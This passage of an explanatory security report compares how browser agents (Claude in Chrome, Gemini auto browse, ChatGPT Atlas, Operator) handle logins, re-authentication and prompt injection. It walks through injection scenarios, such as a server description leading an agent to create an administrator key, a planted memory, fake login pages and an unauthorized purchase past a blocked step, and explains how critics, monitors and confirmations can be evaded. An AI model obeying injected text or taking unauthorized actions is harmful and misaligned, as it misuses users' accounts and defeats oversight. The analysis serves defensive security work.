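A passkey replaces the shared secret with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website has the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or in her password manager. At each login, the website sends a new random value and the device signs it with the private key, so there is no code for an agent to read or copy. The website can also require user verification, which the device performs before signing and records in the signed reply.

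Both 1Password for Claude and a passkey may ask for a fingerprint. With a passkey, the website itself requires a fresh check and receives evidence that it took place. With 1Password for Claude, the user gives her fingerprint to 1Password, and the website receives only a correct password and code. It would receive the same if she had approved the request hours ago, or if an ordinary password manager had filled them in without asking.

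| Proof | What could supply it without a new human act | What the website can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Code or reset link sent by email | An agent with access to the mailbox | Something or somebody can read the mailbox |
| One-time code stored in a password manager | The password manager, if an earlier unlock or approval still counts | The sender can produce the current code |
| Passkey with required user verification | Normally nothing | A device has just checked a fingerprint, face or PIN |

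1Password's integration with Claude does not currently support passkeys. When a site requires one, Claude has to stop and the user has to complete the step herself. If her passkey is stored in 1Password, she may first need to close Claude's tabs, because Agentic Mode also prevents her from using the 1Password extension there. This is inconvenient, but it brings her back to the page before the login or sensitive step goes through.

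The gain disappears if the website offers an easier way to authenticate. A site that asks for a passkey but accepts an emailed code from anyone who clicks "try another way" is only as safe as the user's mailbox. GitHub, for example, accepts several methods for entering sudo mode. If a passkey check opens a two-hour elevation window, the check shows that the user was present at the start, but not that she wanted everything done in those two hours.

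### How often prompt injection succeeds

Once a user is logged in to a site, security depends heavily on whether an attacker can mislead Claude. Anthropic's safety guide reports that attacks on the extension succeeded less than 0.08 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.8, in an internal test that combines attack techniques already known to work.

A newer result covers Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, citing the system card in which Anthropic publishes the model's safety tests. Anthropic listed browser use among the areas with the largest gains over Opus 4.8.

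The summaries of Anthropic's September system cards compare models without giving browser rates. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 Anthropic's most robust model yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it included. If the browser test was among them, the rate has stayed at or near zero. However, the summary also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. None of these results cover Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

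Attack success rates have fallen a long way since the extension first appeared. Geekflare's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Chrome in Research Preview* reports that in the 2025 launch tests, which covered 123 cases across 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded in 23.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them.

Later in 2025 Anthropic used a harder method, in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks the model actually encountered, 8.0 percent worked against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4 percent worked with improved safeguards. For the older Sonnet 4, the safeguards lowered the rate from 13.8 to 2.0 percent, so much of the improvement at that stage came from the software around the model. Because the tests differ, the numbers do not form a single trend line, but the overall improvement is hard to dispute.

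Zero successes in 129 scenarios does not rule out a real risk. If the scenarios were independent trials drawn at random from the attacks Claude will face, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Real attackers pose a greater risk than a random draw of attacks, because they look for whatever the tests missed. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, not limited to browsers, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

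Small rates also add up when an attack is easy to repeat. If the 0.08 percent rate held outside the laboratory, an email that reached 10,000 users of the extension could mislead the agent for up to eight of them. The outcome for those users would depend on which accounts were open in the browser and whether the websites required something Claude could not supply.

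## Browser-enforced confirmations in Gemini in Chrome

Gemini in Chrome is the AI assistant built into Google's browser. Its auto browse feature, launched in January 2026, makes it a browser agent. 9to5Google (2026) reported that a cloud model chooses the actions but they take place on the user's device. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent can access the same sites as the user, including those where she is signed in. Auto browse is therefore a local agent that uses her cookie store, like Comet and Claude in Chrome. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reported that auto browse arrived on Android phones in the US in August for subscribers to two paid plans.

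Google makes both the agent and the browser, whereas Anthropic's extension runs in another company's browser. Google can therefore build some limits into the browser's own code, where a misled model cannot override them. This design, which Parker described in December 2025, restricts which sites the agent can use and requires the user's agreement for certain steps, but it applies the same rules to a site whether or not the user has just re-authenticated there.

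### The planner and the critic

A planning model reads the page and picks the next action, such as clicking a button. Parker calls it inherently vulnerable to prompt injection because it has to read text from strangers. Google tries to make it more resistant by training it on known attacks and by using "spotlighting", techniques that steer the model towards instructions from the user and the system over anything on the page.

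A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks only whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal before the action reaches the browser. The critic receives metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so an injected comment that has manipulated the planner cannot reach the critic directly. If the critic vetoes an action, it gives the planner feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

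Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner but argues that approving or rejecting one action is a simpler job. That is plausible when the injected action is unrelated to the user's task. If a user asked for a summary of comments, a proposal to add an access key would look wrong even to a critic that knew nothing about the page. If the user asked the agent to add a key and the injected text substituted the attacker's key, the action might look right. How often the critic would catch this depends on how much detail the metadata contains, which Parker does not specify.

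A separate classifier model checks every page for prompt injection while the planner works. When it detects an attack, it stops actions based on that page's content.

### Limits on which sites the agent can use

An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. Browsers have long kept origins apart, so a script on one site cannot read the user's mail on another. An agent can bypass this separation by reading private information on one site and typing it into another.

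Google's Agent Origin Sets limit each task to relevant origins and to data the user has chosen to share. In the full design, the agent may read content from origins in a read-only set, and may also click and type on origins in a read-writable set. For a task that takes ingredients from a recipe site and puts them in a shopping cart, the recipe site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. Information from either site could then go only to the shop. Chrome would also withhold embedded frames, such as advertisements, from the agent if their origins were not in either set.

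A gating function that never receives untrusted web content must approve any new origin the planner proposes before it is added. For new pages, including those reached by automatic redirects, a variant of the critic judges whether the origin is relevant to the task. Google also restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones. Otherwise, an attacker could get the agent to put private data into an address and send it out by opening the page.

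### When Chrome asks the user

Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking transactions or personal medical information, and prompts the user to confirm before the agent visits one. The prompt appears whether or not the planner classifies the visit as risky. This is still an agent-side confirmation, but a prompt injection cannot stop the browser from showing it.

The weakness of a fixed list is that it can leave out sensitive sites. Google describes its list by category and gives financial and medical examples. The list may not include code-hosting services or the cloud consoles that companies use to manage rented servers.

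Chrome also asks before Google Password Manager signs in to a site for the agent. The model has no direct access to the password. Permission can last beyond one login, because Chrome's settings list the sites where Gemini may sign in automatically, and each site stays on the list until the user deletes it. By contrast, 1Password for Claude releases a login for a single agent session.

Google does not say whether this permission also covers a password prompt in an already-open session. If it does, the agent could pass re-authentication on a site that accepts a password, much as Comet did with 1Password. A site could prevent this by requiring a passkey with user verification.

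The last kind of question comes before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. 9to5Google reported at launch that users had to press the buy or post button themselves. This is better than asking for general approval in a side panel, because users take the sensitive step themselves with the order or message on the screen.

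Google describes these confirmations more cautiously on its help page, saying that Gemini "may" ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It "aims to" ask before it sends communications, modifies data, submits a web form or schedules an event. Google also lists making a purchase without permission as a mistake the agent could make.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) assures companies that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action, which is a stronger claim than the help page makes. The help page is the better guide to what a user can rely on, because Chrome can hold back an action only if something has recognised it as high-stakes, and for most actions that requires a model's judgment.

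| Safeguard | What decides | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | A model, from metadata | A harmful action looks like part of the task |
| Origin sets | A model judges relevance, and the browser enforces the result | The model admits an unnecessary site, or the attack stays on a permitted one |
| Sensitive-site prompt | A fixed list | The site is not on the list |
| Password Manager prompt | The user's permission for that site | An earlier permission still applies |
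| Limit on model-written addresses | A fixed rule | The attack uses a known, public address |
| Injection classifier | A model, from the page | New wording gets past it |
| Pause before purchases and messages | Largely a model's judgment | The agent's software doesn't recognise the step as consequential |

### What Google has built since the first release

Parker wrote that the first version, unlike the design, tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. The agent could presumably also click and type on a recipe site that it only needed to read.

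Some later work is visible in the code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is based. In a version from June 2026, when the feature is on, Chrome checks the agent's navigation to a new page in this order.

1. An employer's policy can allow or block the address outright.
2. If the policy is silent, built-in safety lists can do the same.
3. If neither settles the matter and the new page has the same origin as the current one, Chrome lets the agent continue without further navigation checks.
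4. For a different origin, Chrome looks up whether the user has already confirmed it. If not, it checks the sensitive-site list, and a match leads to a prompt or a block, depending on a switch.
5. If the origin is not sensitive but is new to the agent, Chrome can request approval from a server or from the user. Another switch can turn this step off.

The first step gives administrators a firm way to exclude a site. It also means that if an employer explicitly allows a cloud console, the agent can navigate there without the sensitive-site prompt, even if the console is on Google's list.

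A separate file of switches in Chromium includes a "dark launch" mode, in which Chrome queries the server about new origins but only logs the response. Another switch makes Chrome check for new sites instead of new origins, which would treat different host names under one domain as the same site. Another setting hides embedded frames in the screenshots the model receives, and belongs to the part of Parker's design that covers reading.

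The code shows what Google's engineers have built, but not which features are turned on for ordinary users. In August 2026, Berschadski repeated that Chrome limits an agent to relevant origins but didn't mention a separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Google has finished the two-set version.

Between April and August, Google added starting a task to the list of confirmations on its help page. The August instructions told users to review Gemini's plan and click "Start Task". Reviewing the plan gives users a chance to catch a misunderstanding, but they approve it before the agent has read most of the pages that could mislead it.

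### A task on a cloud console after re-authentication

Suppose an employee re-authenticates with a passkey on her company's cloud console at 10:00 to change a billing contact. This elevates her session there for a fixed two hours. Her session on a code-hosting service is also elevated, because she re-authenticated there shortly before. At 10:05 she asks Gemini to list idle servers in the console, and she approves the plan. One server's description, written by an outsider, contains a prompt injection.

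In one version of the attack, the text tells the agent to open the code-hosting service and add an access key. That service has a different origin, and the task of listing idle servers gives the agent no reason to go there. If the relevance check works, Chrome stops the navigation, so the agent never uses the elevated session. This is safer than relying on the website, which would have accepted the key without a prompt.

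In another version, the text is an instruction to create an administrator key in the cloud console itself. The console's origin is already permitted because the agent needs to click and type there for the task. Moving from the server list to the key settings is a same-origin navigation, which Chrome would normally allow without further checks. The critic may still veto the new key as unrelated to the request. If it doesn't, the agent should ask the user before modifying data or submitting a form. But if both safeguards miss the step at 10:10, the console creates the key because the session is still elevated, with 110 minutes left.

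If she hadn't re-authenticated at 10:00, Chrome would have applied the same rules, but the console would have required her passkey at 10:10. Because she had, the console skipped the only check that didn't depend on Google's software, and Chrome didn't replace it with another.

An attack is harder to catch when it resembles the task the user requested. If a user asked Gemini to delete idle servers, an injected description could make a working server appear idle. The agent would still be on the right site, deleting a server as requested. A confirmation that named the server would help only if the user knew what that server was for.

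The effect would be the same if the user clicked "Take over task" and re-authenticated halfway through. The console's origin hasn't changed, so the elevation alone doesn't trigger a new prompt from Chrome.

### Whether Chrome considers recent re-authentication

No published Chrome rule appears to depend on the age or elevation of the user's session. Chromium's navigation checks are based on addresses, company policy, lists and earlier approvals. Another Chromium file, from January 2026, lists the reasons the browser can refuse to let the agent act on a page, such as a lookalike domain, a Safe Browsing warning or an IP address in place of a domain name. None of these reasons concerns the session's age or elevation. Google's help page and Berschadski's account of the safeguards do not describe such a rule either.

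A practical reason for this is that websites ordinarily don't signal to the browser that a session is elevated. Chrome could roughly infer it, because it passes on passkey requests and can fill in passwords. It could then require confirmation for every form the agent submits on that site over the next two hours. But Chrome couldn't detect how long the site's elevation window lasted, and it might treat an ordinary login as re-authentication.

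Berschadski says that Chrome extends an employer's access rules from employees to their agents, so an agent cannot open data that the employee may not see. These company controls do not fill the gap. In the console example, the employee is allowed to create keys, so the rules would not stop the agent from creating one that she did not decide to create.

The agent's access to an elevation can also change during a task. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can work in the user's local Chrome, where it can access the sites she is signed in to. If she closes her laptop before the task is finished, Spark might continue in a remote browser. Google describes this as a separate, new browser and not a copy of the local one, so the console elevation should not carry over. If a website there requires a login, the task stops until she takes over.

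### Google's case for several layers

Google does not claim to have solved prompt injection, which Parker calls an "open challenge". Parker says the aim of combining fixed and model-based defences is to make attacks difficult and costly. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes Chrome team guidance that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself, because a language model processes instructions and data as one sequence of text and behaves probabilistically.

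Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, which covers the company's cloud agent, makes the same argument for checks outside the model. It says that "no detector catches every injection attempt" and that each layer should allow for a mistake in another. If an attack fooled the planner once in 50 attempts and the critic missed one bad action in 20, only one attempt in 1,000 would get past both.

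That calculation assumes the two models fail independently. Keeping web content away from the critic helps, because the same persuasive text can't work on both. But attackers can choose actions that resemble the user's request, which are likely to be hard for both models to detect. Origin limits don't help when the attack stays on the permitted site, and re-authentication doesn't help while the session is elevated. An attacker who targets the console in the example therefore faces only some of the listed layers.

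Google tests the agent with automated attacks on malicious practice sites, prioritizing attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as those involving payments or stolen credentials. It also offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who breach the agent's security boundaries. Parker says that attack success rates guide changes to the product but does not publish any, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's figures.

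In 2026, outside researchers reported that they had tricked browser agents, including Gemini in Chrome, into taking harmful actions in logged-in accounts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reported that Google was the only one of five makers to patch every flaw the researchers had found.

A more basic objection is that the agent starts with too much access. Nunzio Fiore, who runs a company that builds and governs AI agents for businesses, argues in Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* that an agent in the browser inherits all the access its user has opened. Origin sets address this well for sites unrelated to the task. For the site where the agent is supposed to work, Google relies on the critic, the confirmations and the user's attention.

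The help page calls monitoring the most important protection and says users are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. But users can visit other sites while auto browse works, and the most expensive plan allows up to 200 requests a day. Few people will watch that many tasks closely, and the product appeals to users because they shouldn't have to.

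## Logged-out mode in ChatGPT Atlas and what replaced it

ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser for Mac that OpenAI released in October 2025 and shut down in August 2026. Its agent worked in the user's own browser, as the agents in Comet and Chrome do, but users could choose whether it could use their logins. In logged-out mode, the agent started a task without access to any of the user's accounts.

OpenAI replaced Atlas with two products. One is a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app with its own cookie store, and the other is an extension that uses the logins in the user's Chrome.

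### One browser, with or without the user's logins

OpenAI's earlier agent had browsed on the company's own computers. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced that the agent could now act directly in the user's browser. After the user turned on agent mode and described a task, the agent worked in their current browsing session.

According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, an agent in logged-in mode could use the sites where the user was already signed in. In logged-out mode, it used no pre-existing cookies and would not be logged in to any of the user's accounts without their specific approval. Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser* illustrates the difference with Gmail. A logged-in agent could read and send the user's email, while a logged-out agent reached only the login page.

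In the code-hosting example, a misled agent in Atlas's logged-in mode could have added the attacker's key at 10:25, because the user's session was still elevated. In logged-out mode, the agent's request would have arrived without her session cookie, and the service would have shown a login page. The agent could not have used her elevated session even if it was still open in another tab of the same browser.

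The agent could probably still have completed its task. If the project was public, the agent could have read the comments without logging in. If it was private, the user would have had to approve a login. That login would normally have given the agent a session on that one site, without the elevation from 10:00.

Logged-out mode did not prevent prompt injection, which could also come from outside the pages the agent visited. Atlas could use memories that ChatGPT had saved in other conversations. Zenity Labs planted a malicious memory in an ordinary ChatGPT chat and found that it affected Atlas's answer to a harmless question. A logged-out agent misled in this way would have had no logged-in account to misuse, but it could still have sent out any private details in the user's request.

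From March 2026, users could sign in to Atlas with several ChatGPT accounts, each with its own browser profile and cookies, according to OpenAI's release notes (*ChatGPT Atlas*). This gave them another way to separate their logins, since someone with work and personal accounts could keep her private logins away from an agent she used for office tasks.

### Who had to judge the risk

The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, recommended logged-out mode for anything that did not require action in the user's accounts (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). He considered logged-in mode most appropriate for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". He wrote that asking the agent to put ingredients in a shopping cart was generally safer than telling it to review emails and do whatever they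 required.

The advice to keep requests narrow is sensible and fairly easy to follow. Deciding which sites to trust is harder, because a reputable company's site can be full of text by strangers. In the example, the agent summarises comments on a well-known code-hosting service, a seemingly narrow task on a trusted site, and one of the comments contains the attack. Stuckey's advice also did not cover recent re-authentication, so a user could have followed it and still given the agent an elevated session.

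Simon Willison, who has blogged at length about prompt injection, called logged-out mode "very smart" but logged-in mode "scary". He objected that OpenAI was leaving security decisions to users, which he considered an unfair burden on almost anyone. He also doubted the company's other defences, because a determined attacker will look for a way past them. But he welcomed OpenAI's plan to detect and block new attack campaigns quickly, since the company can look for patterns across all its users.

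Zenity Labs raised the same objection about unaware users and pointed out that Atlas made the problem worse by keeping a user's first choice of mode as the default for later agent tasks. Someone who once chose logged-in mode for a task that needed her email would probably have kept using it for tasks that needed no account. But Zenity credited OpenAI for making people turn on agent mode explicitly, whereas Comet's model decides when to act.

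The objection is convincing, because users can't predict what text an agent will encounter or list everything their open sessions allow. But they usually know whether a task needs an account, so OpenAI could have started every task logged out and offered a login only when a site required one. Users would then have decided about one specific site, when they could see why the agent needed the login. Zenity Labs advised people to avoid logged-in mode, but a logged-out default would have protected those who never read the advice.

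### Watching as a safeguard

OpenAI also designed the agent to pause on sensitive sites, such as those of banks, unless the user was watching. Stuckey called this "Watch Mode", a name OpenAI had also used in Operator, its earlier remote agent. He said that Atlas would alert the user to the sensitive site and stop the agent if she moved to another tab.

Willison tested Watch Mode on GitHub and an online banking site. It did not seem to activate on either, and Atlas carried on after he switched to another application. This was an informal test by one person just after the launch, so it does not establish how the feature worked later. It does illustrate how Watch Mode, like Chrome's sensitive-site prompt, could fail if the software did not recognise a site as sensitive.

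Even when the pause worked, an active tab was poor evidence that the user agreed to what the agent was doing, because she might have been on the phone or reading another part of the page. Willison compared the feature to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel, and said he wanted to see it working before counting it as meaningful protection.

An agent that the user is watching continues until she intervenes, whereas re-authentication pauses it before it acts. Because the agent may need only seconds to fill in and submit a form, watching is a poor safeguard against a single harmful click. It might still help her notice that the agent has gone to the wrong page.

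### Why blocking a click was not enough

OpenAI also prevented the agent in Atlas from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or using other apps on the computer. These limits protected the user's computer more than their online accounts, because an agent can change an account's settings with ordinary clicks and typing.

SecurityWeek reported that researchers made an unauthorized purchase through Atlas despite a block on the agent's final step. In shopping or any other task, a limit on what an agent may click covers only the routes its maker has thought of, whereas a check by the service applies to the result however the agent reaches it.

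Suppose a shop required a fresh fingerprint for each order. A misled agent could fill the cart and find another way to submit the order, but the shop still wouldn't accept it without the customer's fingerprint. The fingerprint would have to apply to that order alone and not open an elevation window.

### The end of Atlas

OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, about 30 days after the planned announcement on 9 July, according to its notice *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. A later version of that notice, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, confirms that OpenAI has retired the browser but does not repeat the date. Engadget's *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks* (2026) also gives 9 August as the retirement date.

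In its original notice, OpenAI promised options for exporting cookies where available and warned users not to share the files with anyone they did not trust. It now tells former users to sign in to websites again in their new browser, which is less convenient but keeps their old sessions from carrying over.

OpenAI kept the idea of an agent in the user's browser after closing Atlas. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that the company said in March it would combine Atlas with its desktop app and its coding tool, Codex. The closing notice directed people to the new desktop app for longer browser tasks and to the Chrome extension for help in their existing browser.

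### A separate browser in the desktop app

The desktop app's built-in browser runs on macOS and Windows. It keeps its own cookies, so the user has to sign in there before ChatGPT can work in her accounts. She and ChatGPT can see the same page, and ChatGPT can wait while she signs in. OpenAI tells users to type credentials only into the browser, not the chat.

On first use, this is close to Atlas's logged-out mode, because the agent has none of the logins from the user's everyday browser. The difference grows as she signs in to more sites, because the browser can keep those logins. She can clear them in the app's settings, but if she never does, a task that needs only public pages may run in a browser that is also logged in to her email and her employer's systems.

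The built-in browser also supports autofill, password management and extensions. OpenAI does not say on its help page whether ChatGPT can trigger autofill at a re-authentication prompt. If it can, the built-in browser might have the same weakness as Comet, even though it has a separate cookie store, because the password manager would be in the same browser as the agent.

### An extension for the user's own Chrome

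The Chrome extension gives ChatGPT access to the user's existing sessions. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes how users can select "Browser" or "Chrome" in a chat. ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when the extension can use an existing login. This saves the user from signing in again, but it also runs the task with the user's existing cookies, which let an agent do more harm.

In October 2026, OpenAI expanded the extension's abilities. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's Chat mode can read open tabs, while its Work mode can also control them to send messages, fill in forms and download files. Atlas's agent could not download files, so OpenAI has loosened at least one of the old limits.

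In June, OpenAI said that when the extension asked about a new website, users could allow it for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) describes similar choices in OpenAI's guide as of 19 October: permission to use a site once, permission for that site, and permission for all sites.

OpenAI treats browsing history more strictly. ChatGPT has to ask each time before using it, and in June OpenAI offered no "always allow" option for it. OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI still promised to ask before the extension uses history or moves files. A user can therefore give ChatGPT standing permission to act in her email account, but not to read her browsing history. History can reveal a great deal, but a misled agent could do more lasting damage in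 the email account.

In May, the extension's Chrome Web Store listing promised more broadly that the agent "always asks before sensitive actions", which is only agent-side confirmation. OpenAI's June documentation for the extension mentions neither a logged-out mode nor a pause to make sure the user is watching. According to Digital Matters, the current listing advertises that the extension works in the background, which is the opposite of requiring the user to keep the tab in view.

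Administrators of ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can set site rules that users cannot override. These rules do not apply when ChatGPT operates a browser through Computer Use, the feature that lets it control desktop apps. An administrator who blocks the payroll site for the extension would also need to restrict Computer Use, because an employee's agent might otherwise reach the site that way. As with the blocked purchase, the rule closes one way of reaching the account but does not change the account.

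### The two successors on the four questions

The products differ most in the logins and elevations they make available to ChatGPT.

| Question | Built-in browser | Chrome extension |
|---|---|---|
| Could software have performed the act? | The user normally signs in, but a password manager may be able to fill in the password | An existing session works without any new act |
| Was the act for this action? | She may have signed in for the task, but not for each step in it | She usually signed in for her own browsing |
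| How long does its effect last? | Until the site ends the session, she logs out or she clears the cookies | Until the site ends the session, she logs out or she clears the cookies |
| Whose cookie store holds the result? | The desktop app's own | Her Chrome profile |

In the code-hosting example, the extension would have an elevated session after the user re-authenticated in Chrome at 10:00. To let ChatGPT read the comments, she would have to allow the code-hosting site, and that permission would also cover the site's settings pages. If ChatGPT didn't recognise adding the new key at 10:25 as a sensitive step, the service would add the key without a prompt.

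In the built-in browser, the service would prompt her to log in or re-authenticate at 10:25, unless she had already done both there for an earlier step.

The extension's site permissions help more when an attack starts on a different site. If the injected text were in a project tracker and contained an instruction to open the code-hosting service, ChatGPT would have to ask the user before using that service, which would give her a chance to notice the detour. ChatGPT wouldn't ask if she had already chosen to always allow the code-hosting service, perhaps for an unrelated task months earlier.

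A user who needs the extension can still get some of logged-out mode's separation by installing it in a separate Chrome profile, as Anthropic recommends for its own extension. Atlas offered that separation as a choice within agent mode, but in Chrome the user has to set up the profile and remember which one she is using.

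## Handing back control for logins in OpenAI Operator

Operator was a remote browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, nine months before Atlas. It started with none of the user's logins. When a task needed an account, the agent stopped and asked the user to log in through the agent's browser, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). Other remote browsers use the same takeover step. Operator is a useful early case because OpenAI published its rules and test results.

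Operator began as a research preview for US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. In July 2025 OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent, which the company has since withdrawn in favour of ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser. The test results below date from 2025 and describe a product that no longer exists.

### One login, step by step

Operator's model used screenshots of the page to decide where to click and what to type. Suppose a user asked it to reorder last week's groceries from a shop where she had an account.

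1. Operator opened the shop's site and reached the login page. OpenAI had trained it to ask the user to take over at this point, and also for payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.
2. The user took control. She saw the remote browser on her own screen and could click and type in it.
3. She entered her username, her password and any code the shop wanted. Operator took no screenshots during this time and did not collect what she entered.
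4. The shop accepted the login and sent a session cookie to the remote browser, because the request had come from there.
5. She handed control back. Operator started taking screenshots again and continued on a page that was now logged in.

Operator's handing control back to the user depended on the model's training, but a mistake at a login was fairly harmless. If Operator failed to ask for help, it stayed logged out because the website required a password it didn't have. Once the user was logged in, the website had no comparable safeguard.

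A login could also last beyond the task it was made for, because Operator kept session cookies between tasks, although users could log out of every site with one click. Users could also run several tasks at once in separate conversations. If those tasks shared a cookie store, as the persistent cookies suggest, re-authenticating for one task would have elevated the session for the others too.

### Confirmations, Watch mode and refused tasks

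OpenAI ranked tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. In an example from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator could search for a pair of shoes and go to the checkout, but it was supposed to ask the user before completing the purchase. It was also supposed to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells Operator to send an email asking for her account password to be reset. Operator drafts the email and asks whether to send it. It asks at the right moment and names the action, but this is still an agent-side confirmation.

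Operator also had Watch mode, which Atlas later used. On email and some other sensitive sites, Watch mode paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page.

OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions, stock trades and high-stakes decisions such as whether to accept a job applicant. These refusals don't depend on the user paying attention, but the model still has to recognise the task as one it should refuse.

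### How OpenAI tested the safeguards

OpenAI first tested the model with no safeguards and no attacker, using 100 prompts that resembled everyday requests. The model made 13 errors, eight of which were easy to undo within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

Across 607 tasks with the safeguards on, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that required it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. Because the two figures are so close, OpenAI seems to have assumed that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. But a user might well approve a reminder without noticing that the date is wrong.

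OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Without defences, the model was susceptible in 62 percent of them. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced this to 47 percent, and further training reduced it to 23 percent. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

A separate monitor model also checked the screenshots and paused the agent when it detected a possible attack. It caught that one case and all but one of 77 attempts that testers had created. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. At that rate, roughly one in three tasks with 100 screenshots would trigger a false alarm, which might lead some users to dismiss the warning.

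After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79 to 99 percent in a day. The quick repair is reassuring, but the 99 percent probably applies to attacks OpenAI had already studied.

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and repeated some of the tests. It reported the results in an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025).

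| Test | Cases | January 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 607 tasks in 20 categories | 92% | 94%, including every financial transaction |
| Refuses high-risk tasks | Artificially generated set | 94% | No new figure |
| Susceptible to prompt injection | 31 scenarios | 23% | 20% |
| Monitor detects an attack | 77 attempts | 99% | Monitor unchanged |
| Monitor flags a harmless screen | 13,704 screens | 46 screens | Monitor unchanged |

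The improvement on prompt injection amounts to about one scenario. OpenAI also reviewed nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data and concluded that a low risk remained.

These percentages do not estimate how often an attack would succeed in real use. The attacks in all 31 scenarios had worked before, so they were a harder test than a typical web page. But OpenAI told its outside testers to avoid causing real harm, and many of their attacks ran on mock websites or emails. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings might not capture the worst risks.

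Security researcher Jun Kokatsu looked for attacks the defences were not designed to detect, and showed in *Operating Operator* that a malicious page could disguise a harmful step as a small chore within the user's task. Such a step is hard to detect because ordinary browsing is full of small chores, such as closing pop-ups.

OpenAI reported no test of takeover itself. Its figures do not show how often users would recognise a false login page.

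### Judging a login page from a picture

When the user takes over, she has to decide whether the page really belongs to the shop. In her own browser, she could check the address bar, which the page can't control, and her password manager would offer to fill in a login only on the site it was saved for.

In Operator, she saw the whole remote browser as a picture inside OpenAI's page. A password manager in her own browser would normally recognise only OpenAI's address, so she would have had to copy the shop's password across by hand, without the manager checking that the site's address matched the saved login.

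Kokatsu found that a malicious page could show a fake login screen that Operator users could not distinguish from a real one. Tenable's *CVE-2025-7021* (2025), a public vulnerability record from 10 July, rates the flaw as medium severity and lists login credentials among the information an attacker could capture. A week later, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent.

A medium rating is understandable for a flaw that requires the victim's cooperation, but takeover makes that cooperation more likely because the user expects to be asked for a password and her own agent has brought her to the page. To protect her privacy, Operator took no screenshots during takeover, so the monitor, which worked from screenshots, presumably could not inspect the page while she was typing.

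An attacker who obtains the password and a current code can do more than one who misleads the agent. He can enter both on the real website within seconds and receive a session cookie in his own browser, where OpenAI's confirmations, Watch mode and refusals don't apply. If the site accepts the password for re-authentication, he can also elevate his session whenever he likes.

OpenAI has since added a phishing check to sign-in requests in ChatGPT Work's cloud browser.

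### Why a passkey resists a false page

A password works for anyone who has it, and so does a login code for the short time it remains valid. *Cross-Device Authentication (Hybrid Transport)*, an article on signing in with a phone's passkey, notes that attackers can trick users into typing codes from an authenticator app into a phishing site.

A passkey works only with the website it was created for. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, therefore calls these credentials "scoped".

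1. The browser compares the address of the page with the site whose passkey the page is requesting. If they do not belong together, it refuses the request.
2. The browser records the page's origin and the website's random challenge in a small file, and the user's device signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of that file. The website checks both the file and the signature, so it rejects a signature made for another origin.

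Neither step depends on the user's judgement. Even if a fake page fools her and she is willing to give her fingerprint, her device won't produce a signature that the real shop accepts.

### Whether a passkey works in a remote browser

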